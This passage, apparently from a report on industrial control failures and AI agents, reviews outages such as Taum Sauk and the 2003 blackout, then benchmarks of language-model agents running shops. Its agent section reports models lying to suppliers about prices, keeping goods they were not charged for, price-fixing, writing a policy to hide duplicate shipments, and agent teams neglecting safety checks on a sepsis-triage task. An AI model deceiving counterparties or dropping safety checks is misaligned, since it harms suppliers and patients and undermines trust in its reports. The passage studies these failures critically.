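Water Power Magazine reports that the staff of Missouri's utility regulator called the breach "entirely avoidable" because AmerenUE had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable. This seems fair, since AmerenUE had diagnosed the fault correctly but kept filling the reservoir close to the top while relying on an instrument it knew was loose. The company's staff compared the reading with the actual water level only once a week.

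### Cross-checks, and why two sensors fail together

Comparing the three pressure sensors could reveal that one was faulty, but not that the pipe holding all three had moved, because sensors that agree can share the same error.

A spare sensor helps much less when the same fault can affect both sensors. Suppose each of two sensors is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. If one error in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a loose pipe, both are wrong about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often. A third sensor on the same pipe would hardly help, because the shared cause would affect it too.

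It is better to compare the reading with a different kind of measurement. At Taum Sauk the pumps themselves provided one, because with both running, the water normally rose a foot (30 cm) every six to eight minutes. An alarm could have used the rule

measured rise ÷ expected rise < 0.5, over 20 minutes

Early on December 11, three days before the breach, the level reading rose 5 cm in 20 minutes when it should have risen about 90 cm, so it showed only 6% of the expected rise. On the night of December 13 it showed 38%. The control system recorded how fast the level was changing but had no alarm for an implausible rate.

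The reservoir sensors could also be compared with another pressure sensor, on the pipe down to the turbines. The gap between their readings changed sharply on December 2 and December 13. But the gap also varied with the water temperature over the year, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would have been unreliable. Comparing each day's gap with the previous week's would probably have worked better.

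The engineer who made the backup harder to trigger was trying to solve a real problem, since a plant that keeps stopping for no reason is expensive to run. Adding a third probe would have been safer. Suppose each probe independently has a 1% chance of missing a real overflow and a 1% chance of giving a false signal.

| Rule for stopping the pumps | Chance of missing an overflow | Chance of a false stop |
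|---|---|---|
| Either of two probes | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two probes | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three probes | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring a signal from both probes, instead of either one, makes a missed overflow about 200 times as likely. Requiring signals from two of three probes gives up very little protection and prevents nearly all the false stops. None of these rules helps if all the probes are higher than the top of the wall.

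A learned controller would have received the same low readings as the old one. Machine learning could help with the cross-checks, since a model can learn how thousands of readings normally move together. But a model that updates continuously might learn to treat the readings from a slowly loosening pipe as normal.

### The grid model and the silent alarms of 2003

Taum Sauk's records, like its pipe, were in poor condition. Within about a month in late 2004, field notes, an email and a drawing gave three different heights for the lower backup probe, and by the following September the probe was at a fourth height. Anyone who relied on the drawing would have thought the probe was 9 cm below the lowest part of the wall, when it was actually 12 cm above.

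Software can also work from outdated records, and this contributed to one of the largest blackouts in North American history on August 14, 2003. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes failures at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, and at MISO, which oversaw the regional grid's reliability. Both relied on conventional software.

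| Time | Computers | Power lines |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's grid model stops giving usable results | The model lists a line as in service that is actually out |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected the model, but its automatic run is still off | |
| 14:02 | | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and shuts off |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails | |
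| 14:54 | The backup server fails | |
| 15:05–15:41 | FirstEnergy's operators receive no alarms | Three of the utility's main lines touch trees and shut off |
| 16:04 | MISO's model is fully automatic again | |
| 16:06 | | Another main line fails and the blackout begins to spread |

MISO's model estimated the flow on every line from measurements and a list of the lines in service. A second program then calculated what would happen if any one line or power station failed. Suppose two identical lines carry 600 MW to a city. If both are listed as in service, the model calculates 300 MW on each. But if one is actually out, the meters show 600 and 0, and the model can't find a solution that fits.

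This happened to MISO twice in one afternoon, because nobody had set up an automatic link between the status of certain lines and the model. The first time, an analyst turned off the schedule that ran the model every five minutes while looking for the fault. The analyst fixed the fault but forgot to turn the schedule back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then the line in southern Ohio had shut off. An engineer suspected that line at 15:09, but a MISO operator wrongly insisted that it was in service. Another 20 minutes passed before somebody phoned the neighboring grid organization to check.

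FirstEnergy's operators had no warning that their alarm software had stalled, because the screen looked the same as it did on a quiet day. The control system was still collecting correct data, but operators relied on alarms to identify which data mattered. A backup server protects against broken hardware, but not against a fault that moves with the software. When the first server failed, the system moved the stalled alarm program to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later.

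FirstEnergy's computer staff learned from automatic messages that the servers had failed. They had restarted the main server by 15:08, and their diagnostics showed every program running. They didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and they didn't learn that the alarms weren't working until 15:42, when an operator told them.

Operators had plenty of clues by then. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59. Paper charts kept rolling, but their pens drew straight lines. Callers reported trouble on power lines that looked normal in the control room. At 14:32 a neighboring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly shut off, and the operator dismissed the report because FirstEnergy's own system showed nothing. By 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout, and the task force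 thinks even that may have been too late.

An alarm system can also be set up to signal its own failure, but FirstEnergy's wasn't. For example, a separate device can send a test alarm every minute and sound a bell if it doesn't arrive. After a restart, staff should create a fake fault and ask the operators whether they can see it. Displays should show the age of each reading, so that a frozen number doesn't look current.

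*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organization responsible for grid reliability standards, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organizations, and argues against explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". The failure of the three FirstEnergy lines supports this view. They were carrying between 44% and 93% of their emergency limits, so they weren't overloaded. They failed because the trees beneath them had grown too tall. But technical explanations are still useful, because they show which checks a company should have paid for.

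### How Amazon's automation applied an old plan

FirstEnergy's operators had to act on outdated information themselves, but automation can act on it before anyone notices. This happened at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the resulting outage to ordinary automation and doesn't mention any learned model.

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many other services depend on. Computers find its address through DNS, the internet's directory. One AWS program regularly writes a new plan for which addresses DNS should list, and three copies of a second program carry out the plans.

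1. Copy A checks that plan 100 is newer than the one in force. It starts applying the plan but runs into long delays.
2. Copy B picks up plan 110 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. Copy A, relying on its earlier check, replaces plan 110 with plan 100 at DynamoDB's main address.
4. Copy B finishes by deleting very old plans. It deletes plan 100, and with it every address in the main entry.

Because the active plan no longer existed, the automation couldn't apply another one. AWS's engineers had to repair the directory by hand, which took more than two and a half hours. Some other services took about another 12 hours to recover. For example, a system that manages servers had so many connections to renew that they timed out before it could finish. The engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited new work and restarted parts of the system. AWS switched off the planning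 automation worldwide until it could correct the fault.

AWS ran three copies of the second program so that updates would continue if one failed. But running several copies also made this fault possible, since a single copy couldn't have overwritten a newer plan with an older one in this way.

The same thing could happen in a factory. Suppose an optimizer sends a plan with a high feed rate at 9:00, then one with a lower rate at 9:05 because a pump has failed. If the first plan is delayed and arrives at 9:06, the plant returns to the high rate with one pump out of service. To prevent this, the controller should compare the arriving plan's number with that of the plan in force at the moment of the change, and reject the arriving plan if it is older. Checking the plan when the optimizer sends it isn't enough, because the delay happens afterwards. Each plan should also have an expiry time, and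 cleanup software should never delete a plan that is in use.

This matters more for AI that takes a long time to compute an answer. BCOOLER had to decide within a minute, but if a planning system takes half an hour, its plan may be out of date when it finishes because the plant has changed.

### Clocks and full disks

Some software faults appear only on a particular date. The control system at the Tiwai Point aluminum smelter in New Zealand didn't allow for December 31, 1996, the 366th day of the year. According to Gifford, who covered the risk of similar faults in 2000, the system crashed at midnight on December 30. A smelter in Tasmania that belonged to the same company, Comalco, crashed because its software had the same mistake, so having a second site was no protection.

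*Y2K*, an undated set of class slides, says that temperature control failed and that replacing the damaged equipment would cost more than NZ$1 million. The cost is less certain than the cause, because the slides are a weak source and Comalco doesn't seem to have published an inquiry.

A year of faultless operation would not have revealed the smelter's fault on day 366. Operators can find such faults by setting the clock forward on a test copy of the system. One date to try is January 19, 2038. Many older computers count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and store the count in a space that holds at most 2,147,483,647, which they will reach that morning. Some equipment installed today will probably still be in use then.

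Full disks are easier to predict. Suppose a controller stores readings from 930 sensors every second, at 16 bytes each. It would write about 1.3 GB a day and fill a 1,000 GB disk in a little over two years. The disk would not fill during a test lasting a few months.

In August 2023, Toyota had to stop all 14 of its assembly plants in Japan because the servers that processed parts orders ran out of disk space and stopped working. According to the company's September 6 statement, this happened during regular maintenance on August 27, while staff were deleting and reorganizing old data. The backup servers ran on the same system and failed in the same way. The plants restarted on August 30, after Toyota moved the data to a larger server.

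No AI was involved, and nothing was wrong with the robots or the assembly lines. The failure occurred during maintenance, so regular upkeep can cause a stoppage if nobody first checks that there is enough disk space for it. A plant could set an alarm for when the disk has 90 days of space left at the current rate, and give the backup its own disk.

### Neglected security and unchecked updates

On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. A month later, CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that the weaknesses included remote access that required only a password and equipment that still had its factory password. Both are failures of basic upkeep that can be fixed without new technology.

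The attackers damaged some control equipment, and grid operators lost contact with the wind and solar farms. But the farms kept generating, and the heat supply continued. The local controls evidently didn't need outside instructions to keep running. A site that depended on a remote AI for every setpoint could have lost its controller along with the connection.

Installing every security update as soon as it appears is also risky for plants. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines couldn't restart normally, and somebody had to repair them one by one. At an unattended site, that could mean sending a technician to every computer.

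CrowdStrike found that the update used 21 inputs, while the program supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the last input, so the mismatch had caused no trouble, and the company hadn't caught it in testing. The update contained detection rules rather than a learned model, but a new version of an AI model can fail in much the same way, for example if it expects a sensor reading that the plant doesn't supply.

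CrowdStrike also hadn't tried the file on a small group of customers first. If it had sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A plant can do the same on a smaller scale by installing an update on a test copy, then on one of two redundant controllers, and leaving the other alone for a week. When attackers are already using the flaw that an update fixes, a week may be too long, and the plant should cut off remote access to the affected equipment until it has finished testing.

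Testing has to cover the plant's own changes as well. After the Taum Sauk breach, AmerenUE found that the program for one of the two pumps contained a misspelled name, so the program could never have received the signal from the backup probes. The mistake made no difference that morning because that pump had stopped before the water reached the probes. But the plant had no formal procedure for testing changes to its control programs, so whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

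### When the supplier ends support

FirstEnergy's control system had been in service since 1995 and had its last major update in 1998. By 2003 it wasn't running the latest version, and the utility had already decided to replace it with a system from another supplier. The alarm program had failed before, but the staff didn't recognize this kind of failure, and it is unclear whether a newer version would have avoided it. Late on the day of the blackout, they established in a call with the supplier, GE, that only a complete restart of the system would have fixed the problem. A company whose supplier has ended support may not be able to get this kind of help.

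The equipment keeps working after support ends, so it's easy to put off replacing it. But newly discovered security flaws go unfixed, spare parts become scarce, and the people who understood the system leave. Microsoft released Windows 10 in 2015 and ended standard support for it in October 2025. A plant built to last 30 years would outlast support for about three such versions. Owners can sometimes delay replacement by paying for extra years of updates or isolating an old computer from other networks.

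Products that depend on the supplier's servers can lose functions as soon as support ends. In October 2025 Google ended support for its oldest Nest thermostats. They still control the heating, but owners can no longer adjust them from a phone. An industrial controller that computes its decisions in the supplier's cloud would stop sending setpoints altogether.

A learned controller installed on site would keep running without its supplier, but its owner might be unable to retrain it. The contract should therefore give the owner a copy of the model, its training data, any simulator used to train it and the software needed to build a new version. It should also require the supplier to give long notice before ending support. Yokogawa's consultant estimated that deploying one of its AI controllers takes one to two years, so a plant given six months' notice would have to rely on an aging model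 for at least six months after support ended.

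## Checking AI agents that manage production and purchasing

The controllers described so far hold a temperature, a liquid level or a voltage within limits. Somebody still has to decide what the plant will make next week, which parts to buy, who works on Saturday and whether to stop a machine for repairs. Researchers and a few companies have started giving these decisions to agents built on large language models. Nearly all the published evidence comes from shops and simulations, so a claim that an AI manages a real factory should require much more evidence than a good score.

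### Slow and ambiguous feedback

A control loop gets a new reading within seconds, but a purchase can take weeks to show its effect. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) describes a simulated factory that makes boards from chips and monitors from boards. If the manager buys chips in period 1, the factory makes boards in period 2 and monitors in period 3, ships the monitors in period 4 and gets paid in period 5. If a period is a week, the money arrives four weeks after the purchase, and the manager has had to make many other decisions by then.

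In another of their examples, customers want four monitors in each of ten periods, but nobody can buy chips in periods 3 to 6. Three conventional planning programs each ran this factory, once with advance notice of the shortage and once without.

| Planning program | Warning of the shortage | Monitors delivered on time | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | None until it began | 24 of 40 | 919 |
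| Moving window | In period 1 | 28 of 40 | 1,131 |
| Moving window with buffer stock | In period 1 | 40 of 40 | 1,732 |
| All remaining periods at once | In period 1 | 40 of 40 | 1,766 |

Without the warning, an owner could not have used the results to tell the three programs apart. With it, the last two delivered equally well, but one earned less, mainly because it bought and stored more material. A factory manager may therefore meet every delivery date while wasting money, or miss many despite doing as well as anyone could. In a real plant, staff absences and machine repairs make the results even harder to interpret.

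### How a language model does a manager's job

A language model only produces text. To make it an agent, engineers connect it to a program that carries out certain requests in that text, called tool calls. The work then goes in a loop:

1. Something happens, such as the arrival of an email or the start of a new day.
2. The program sends the model this news, along with its standing instructions and recent messages.
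3. The model requests a tool, for example one that looks up the stock of chips. The program runs it and returns the result.
4. The model requests more tools, such as one that emails a supplier, until it has nothing more to do. Then it waits for the next event.

The model's weights normally stay fixed during the job, so it doesn't learn from experience as BCOOLER did through daily retraining. It can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so early messages drop out over a long job. The model has to write anything it will need later in notes it can search. It uses these notes for much of what a human manager would use memory for, and their quality matters a great deal after the first few weeks.

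### A simulated year with one vending machine

The best-known long test is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine from storage and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per simulated day.

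Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* reported an average final balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, which beat rival models from OpenAI and Google. By September, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, at about an eighth of Astra's computing cost. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. This figure doesn't come from actual play, but it suggests that the best agent makes about a quarter of what is possible.

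A balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Claude Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was paying a competitor $1.00 per soda when it was actually paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged for. The instructions may be partly to blame, since they tell the agent that only its year-end bank balance counts. This behavior would later hurt a factory that buys from the same few suppliers for twenty years, and a one-year test misses most of that harm.

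Researchers have built similar tests around a supermarket, online stores and, in *AutoVend* (2026), vending machines at several sites. These tests all involve buying and selling finished goods, so they leave out the production lines that make a factory harder to manage.

### Real shops

Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude lost money, let employees talk it into steep discounts, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

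Anthropic then gave the agent newer models and better tools, including customer-management software, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this second phase went on. Because it made these changes over the same period, it is hard to tell how much the newer models helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained.

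In December 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tested a kiosk run by one Claude agent, with a second agent as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up broke. The second agent's supervision was not enough to protect it from manipulation.

Andon Labs' most ambitious trial is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, which alone would use up the $100,000 in about 13 months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders in the first two weeks,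 and said Luna forecast a profit within three months.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop had not made a profit four months after opening. The dismissal shows how an agent can lose track of its own notes. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy, but months later was no longer applying it to a worker who came late for 17 of 23 shifts. It kept giving warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reassess the worker. They reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal themselves.

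The policy was correct and still on file, but nothing prompted Luna to look for it. A simple program that sent Luna the policy after every third late arrival would have solved this. In a factory, the forgotten policy could be a rule to order a spare pump seal whenever someone takes the last one from the shelf.

### Simulated factories and trials on equipment

The best-known factory test uses Factorio, a computer game in which players mine ore and build machines that make parts for other machines. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) gave agents 33 limited tasks and also let them build the largest factory they could on an open map. The agents, which played by writing programs, found useful improvements such as electric drills but failed at complicated production such as electronic circuits. The models tested are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence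 about current ones. The game also tests building a factory more than running one, since it has no price negotiations or staff absences.

Wodecki and colleagues' simulator is closer to management because it connects purchasing, repairs, storage, deliveries and cash. A team of language-model agents in three roles completed four runs on it, totaling 159 periods. The runs mainly show that the simulator works. Its example factory uses invented figures, so its profits would mean little to an owner without data from a real company.

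Trials on production equipment have given agents much narrower jobs. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* reports that 88% of the process sequences that agents wrote for a modular production system ran successfully and did what they were meant to do. That is impressive for instructions in ordinary language, but at that rate a plant running 50 new sequences a day would have about six failures a day for someone to fix. The agents at Siemens' factory in Erlangen only propose schedules, and a person makes the final plan.

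Agents also need to understand what the machines are doing. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested six leading models on questions about sensor data from industrial robots. Scores corrected for guessing stayed well below 50% on three of its four levels. Giving the models tools such as a forecasting program and a search of the manuals didn't improve the overall result. The paper concludes that until models improve at this, "they have no business on the factory floor". GPT-5.1, which did best on the level that tested decisions, is now an old model, so the scores are probably out of date. Plant managers could reasonably ask for a new run of the test before letting an agent decide when to repair a robot.

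### A delivery that hadn't arrived

A wrong belief does more damage than a forgotten rule, because the agent keeps acting on it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the original version of the vending test, describes a well-known case involving Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

1. The agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived.
2. It tried to stock the machine with the missing goods, and the attempt failed.
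3. It didn't wait for the delivery, and eventually decided to close the business.
4. The simulation had no way to close it, so the $2 daily fee continued. The agent took this for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

Checking the storage room again a few days later would have stopped the chain, because every later step depended on the first mistake.

In a factory, the same error could spread in more ways. Suppose an agent reads a shipping notice and writes "16,000 chips arrived Monday" in its notes, when the chips have only been shipped. It cancels a backup order, calls in a crew for Tuesday and promises a customer delivery on Friday. On Tuesday the production line stands still because there are no chips. If the agent trusts its note, the most likely explanation is a broken machine, so it orders a repair. The plant has now paid for an idle crew and an unnecessary repair, and it has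 no backup order. The false note also looks more reliable than before, because four later entries refer to it.

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes an experiment with a modular factory in which a single agent solved 93% of the test problems when the software gave it the live state of the equipment. Without that information, the agent solved 88%, because it had trouble telling real defects from its own wrong guesses about the factory's state.

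Live data should therefore take priority over notes. The agent could write "supplier's email of June 3 promises chips on June 7, not yet in stock", which keeps the promise separate from the delivery. Before any step that is expensive to undo, such as canceling the backup order, ordinary software can check the stock count and block the step if the count is zero. Amazon's automation lacked such a last-minute check when it applied an old plan.

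People should also read the agent's notes from time to time, because a bad rule can be as harmful as a false fact. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had written a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Such a policy can do more harm than a single dishonest email because it can affect every later order.

### Why teams of agents check less

A company might hope that several agents would catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programming agents. The study covered five Claude models, and all the agents in a team used the same model.

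In one task, the agents wrote software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Nobody could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27, which costs

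(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The budget would cover only 14 treatments, enough for half the cases at best. The test therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams tended to give up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, against 12 to 17 for the others. So a model's good behavior alone, or in a team on one task, is a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

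Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in crowds where everybody expects someone else to help. They had another model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to find out that it missed patients. When a team did find out, its agents more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Controlling statistically for these behaviors shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. This doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The remedies that worked make the explanation more convincing.

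| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, even with a focus on safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Every programmer is responsible for overall safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Programmers report concerns to the manager | Didn't close the gap |
| Group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| The manager first writes a safety document | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
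| One programmer leads on safety and may change any file | Worked with three of the five models |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Reliably matched single agents |

The combination also worked best on the news task, though an 8-point gap remained with Opus 4.6. The third set of tasks was writing consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. There, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent.

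These tasks resemble plant management in that each agent handles one part of the job, and the harm appears only when the parts are combined. Suppose a scheduling agent postpones a pump repair to finish an order, while a purchasing agent cancels the spare pump to save money. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they leave the plant with a worn pump and no replacement. People do this too. In 2003, FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the alarm server but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

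I wouldn't expect the 59-point gap to carry over to a factory, because the differences between the settings affect its size. A programmer can test a whole program in minutes and undo a bad change, while a bad schedule in a plant may take weeks to show, and a spoiled batch can't be recovered. Neglected checks therefore probably do more harm in a plant than in programming, and a proposal for a client has no physical consequences. But plants also have interlocks and experienced staff, and their goals can usually be met together. The remedy is easy enough to adopt even if the effect is a different size.

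In a plant, the safety lead would need the power to halt an order or call a person, but should have no access to the interlocks. Official guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions at all, so a human may be the better choice for the role.

### Have newer models solved these problems?

Newer agents have probably solved some of these problems. The best Vending-Bench 2 score almost doubled between February and September 2026. According to Andon Labs, the top models keep using their tools steadily through the simulated year, with no sign of the decline that ruined many early runs. The benchmark has also added better tools for notes and reminders. The incident in which an agent tried to contact the FBI is too old to be a good reason to dismiss current agents.

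A newer model is not always a better manager. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235 on the test, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. Behavior can also improve or worsen from one model to another. Opus 5 joined or proposed price-fixing in all six of its games against other agents, while Opus 5.5 never took part in it. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Sol did. A plant that swaps one model for another should test the new one as carefully as it would test a retrained controller.

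The vending scores above also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. These were office tasks, so the results don't show how the models would do in a factory, but they make it harder to argue that the latest models are ready to manage one alone.

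Results with real money are worse than those in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent and run their own online businesses. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on display were losing money, with a combined 12 sales and about $2,700 in losses. New businesses often lose money at first, and these losses are small. Still, agents shouldn't have sole control of a factory's purchasing budget when they can't yet make a profit on simple products like greeting cards.

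For now, the sensible arrangement is to let agents draft orders and schedules and have ordinary software enforce limits on spending and stock. The owner can then compare the drafts with what the human manager did over a full cycle of purchases, production and payments that includes at least one shortage.

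## Planning fallbacks and human takeover

A learned controller on a reactor may need a replacement within seconds, whereas an agent that drafts purchase orders can usually be down for a day while somebody fixes it. The reactor's owner therefore has to choose the replacement before the AI goes into service. The fallback plan has to specify what triggers a switch away from the AI, what takes over, how to transfer control without abruptly disturbing the process, and what state each piece of equipment should go to if every controller fails.

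### Triggers and replacements

The trigger should match how fast the trouble can grow. For a reactor, a plan might look like this:

| Trigger | Wait | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| A reading passes an operating limit | None | Conventional controller |
| The AI misses its deadline for an answer | One or two cycles | Conventional controller |
| A sensor the AI needs sticks or goes silent | Seconds to minutes | Conventional controller that doesn't use that sensor |
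| Performance declines slowly | Days | Conventional controller, at a planned time |
| An operator presses the button | None | Conventional controller or manual control |
| No controller has a reliable reading | None | Automatic move to a safe state |

After any switch away from AI control, the AI should wait for an operator to turn it back on, as BCOOLER did after a manual switch. If it resumed as soon as the temperature fell below its limit, the plant could keep switching back and forth. Logging the switches would also give the owner a count of takeovers, which companies rarely publish.

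The fallback controller's settings also go out of date. If it has sat idle for two years, they still suit the heat exchanger when it was clean and the feed the plant used then. The best test is to run the plant on the fallback regularly. Doing this one day a month would give up about 3% of whatever the AI saves, which seems worthwhile to confirm that the fallback works. The fallback also has to work without the AI's computer and network connection, since a lost connection is one of the most likely reasons for needing it.

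### Avoiding a jolt

Suppose an AI moves the steam valve on the heated tank directly and is holding the tank at 78 °C with the valve 40% open. The idle PID controller is still set to 80 °C, so it has registered an error of 2 °C for weeks, and its accumulated term has grown until its output is 100%. If the controller took over now, the valve would jump from 40% to fully open.

The remedy is to keep correcting the accumulated term while the controller is idle:

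accumulated term = actual valve opening − *k*p × error

At 5 percentage points per degree, this gives 40 − 5 × 2 = 30%. When the PID controller takes over, its output is 10 + 30 = 40%, so the valve stays where it is and then opens gradually as the tank warms toward 80 °C. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. An AI that only chooses setpoints is easier to replace, because the PID loop never stops running. The fallback can raise the setpoint from 78 °C to 80 °C over, say, 20 minutes.

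A smooth, or "bumpless", transfer is the wrong choice if the AI's last action caused the problem. If a faulty model has just opened the valve fully, a bumpless transfer leaves it fully open at the handover. The plan therefore also needs a faster switch for when a limit has been broken, which moves the valve straight to a value that engineers chose beforehand.

### When stopping is safe

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant that shows why switching everything off is a poor plan. A pump draws methanol from a tank, and nitrogen flows in to keep up the pressure. If the nitrogen stops while the pump is running, the pressure drops, air can get in and mix with the methanol vapor, and in the worst case the tank implodes. Stopping the pump protects the tank because the pressure stops falling, but the plant loses production.

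The pump should therefore stop when its controller fails, and the nitrogen should keep flowing. A spring can hold the nitrogen valve open without electricity or software. The order of shutdown also matters. A general stop command that closed the nitrogen valve a minute before it stopped the pump would create the hazard it was meant to prevent.

Some equipment can't be stopped safely. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the example of an aircraft in the air, which a person or machine has to keep stable. It recommends automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. Where a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

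### What the interlock must not share with the AI

According to HSE's *Functional safety*, companies normally design ordinary control systems to maximize production rather than prevent accidents, but failures of these systems can lead to accidents. An AI controller is one of these ordinary systems. If it shares parts with the safety interlock, a single fault can create a hazard and disable the protection against it.

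As the heated tank showed, it is dangerous for the AI and the interlock to share a thermometer. If they share software, a crash or faulty update can disable both at once. If they share a power supply, a power failure can disable the interlock while the AI's last command stays in effect. The interlock should have its own supply, and its shutoff valve should need power to stay open, so that a power cut closes it. Equipment like the nitrogen valve should instead open when it loses power. The AI should also be unable to change the interlock's settings.

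Even a little sharing does a lot of harm. Suppose the AI causes a dangerous situation once in ten years, and the interlock fails to respond 1% of the time. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that 5% of the AI's dangerous failures come from a shared power supply and disable the interlock too. The yearly risk becomes

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.006

or about one accident in 170 years, nearly six times as many. A better interlock would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared supply.

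HSE lists the defenses as diverse technology, independent utilities, maintenance and test procedures, and physical separation. Maintenance procedures are easy to overlook, but a technician who calibrates both systems' thermometers with the same faulty reference gives them the same error, even though the systems share no equipment.

### Bainbridge's argument

Many fallback plans end with a person taking over. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation makes this harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, including emergencies. Operators who only watch a process also lose the practice they need to control it.

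An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing. Bainbridge points out that the ability to judge the timing and size of adjustments is among the first skills people lose without practice, so a veteran who has only watched a screen for years may control the process like a beginner. When the operator takes over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the work requires more skill than usual. It will also be hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the operator's clumsy correction.

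Operators who take over from an automated system also lack knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called to the screen by an alarm hasn't had that time. Watching the display more closely isn't a realistic remedy, because even highly motivated people can't maintain visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

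Bainbridge wrote about conventional automation and offered few measurements. Her argument seems to apply at least as strongly to learned controllers, since an operator may never have understood why the AI moved the valves.

### How fast skills fade

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) measured skill loss on a simulated wastewater plant. In three studies, 240 engineering students learned to start the plant, which took at least 13 steps. A week later, three quarters had a refresher of about half an hour. In the third week, all the students started the plant again without help. The table shows their mistakes in the first and third weeks as a share of all possible mistakes.

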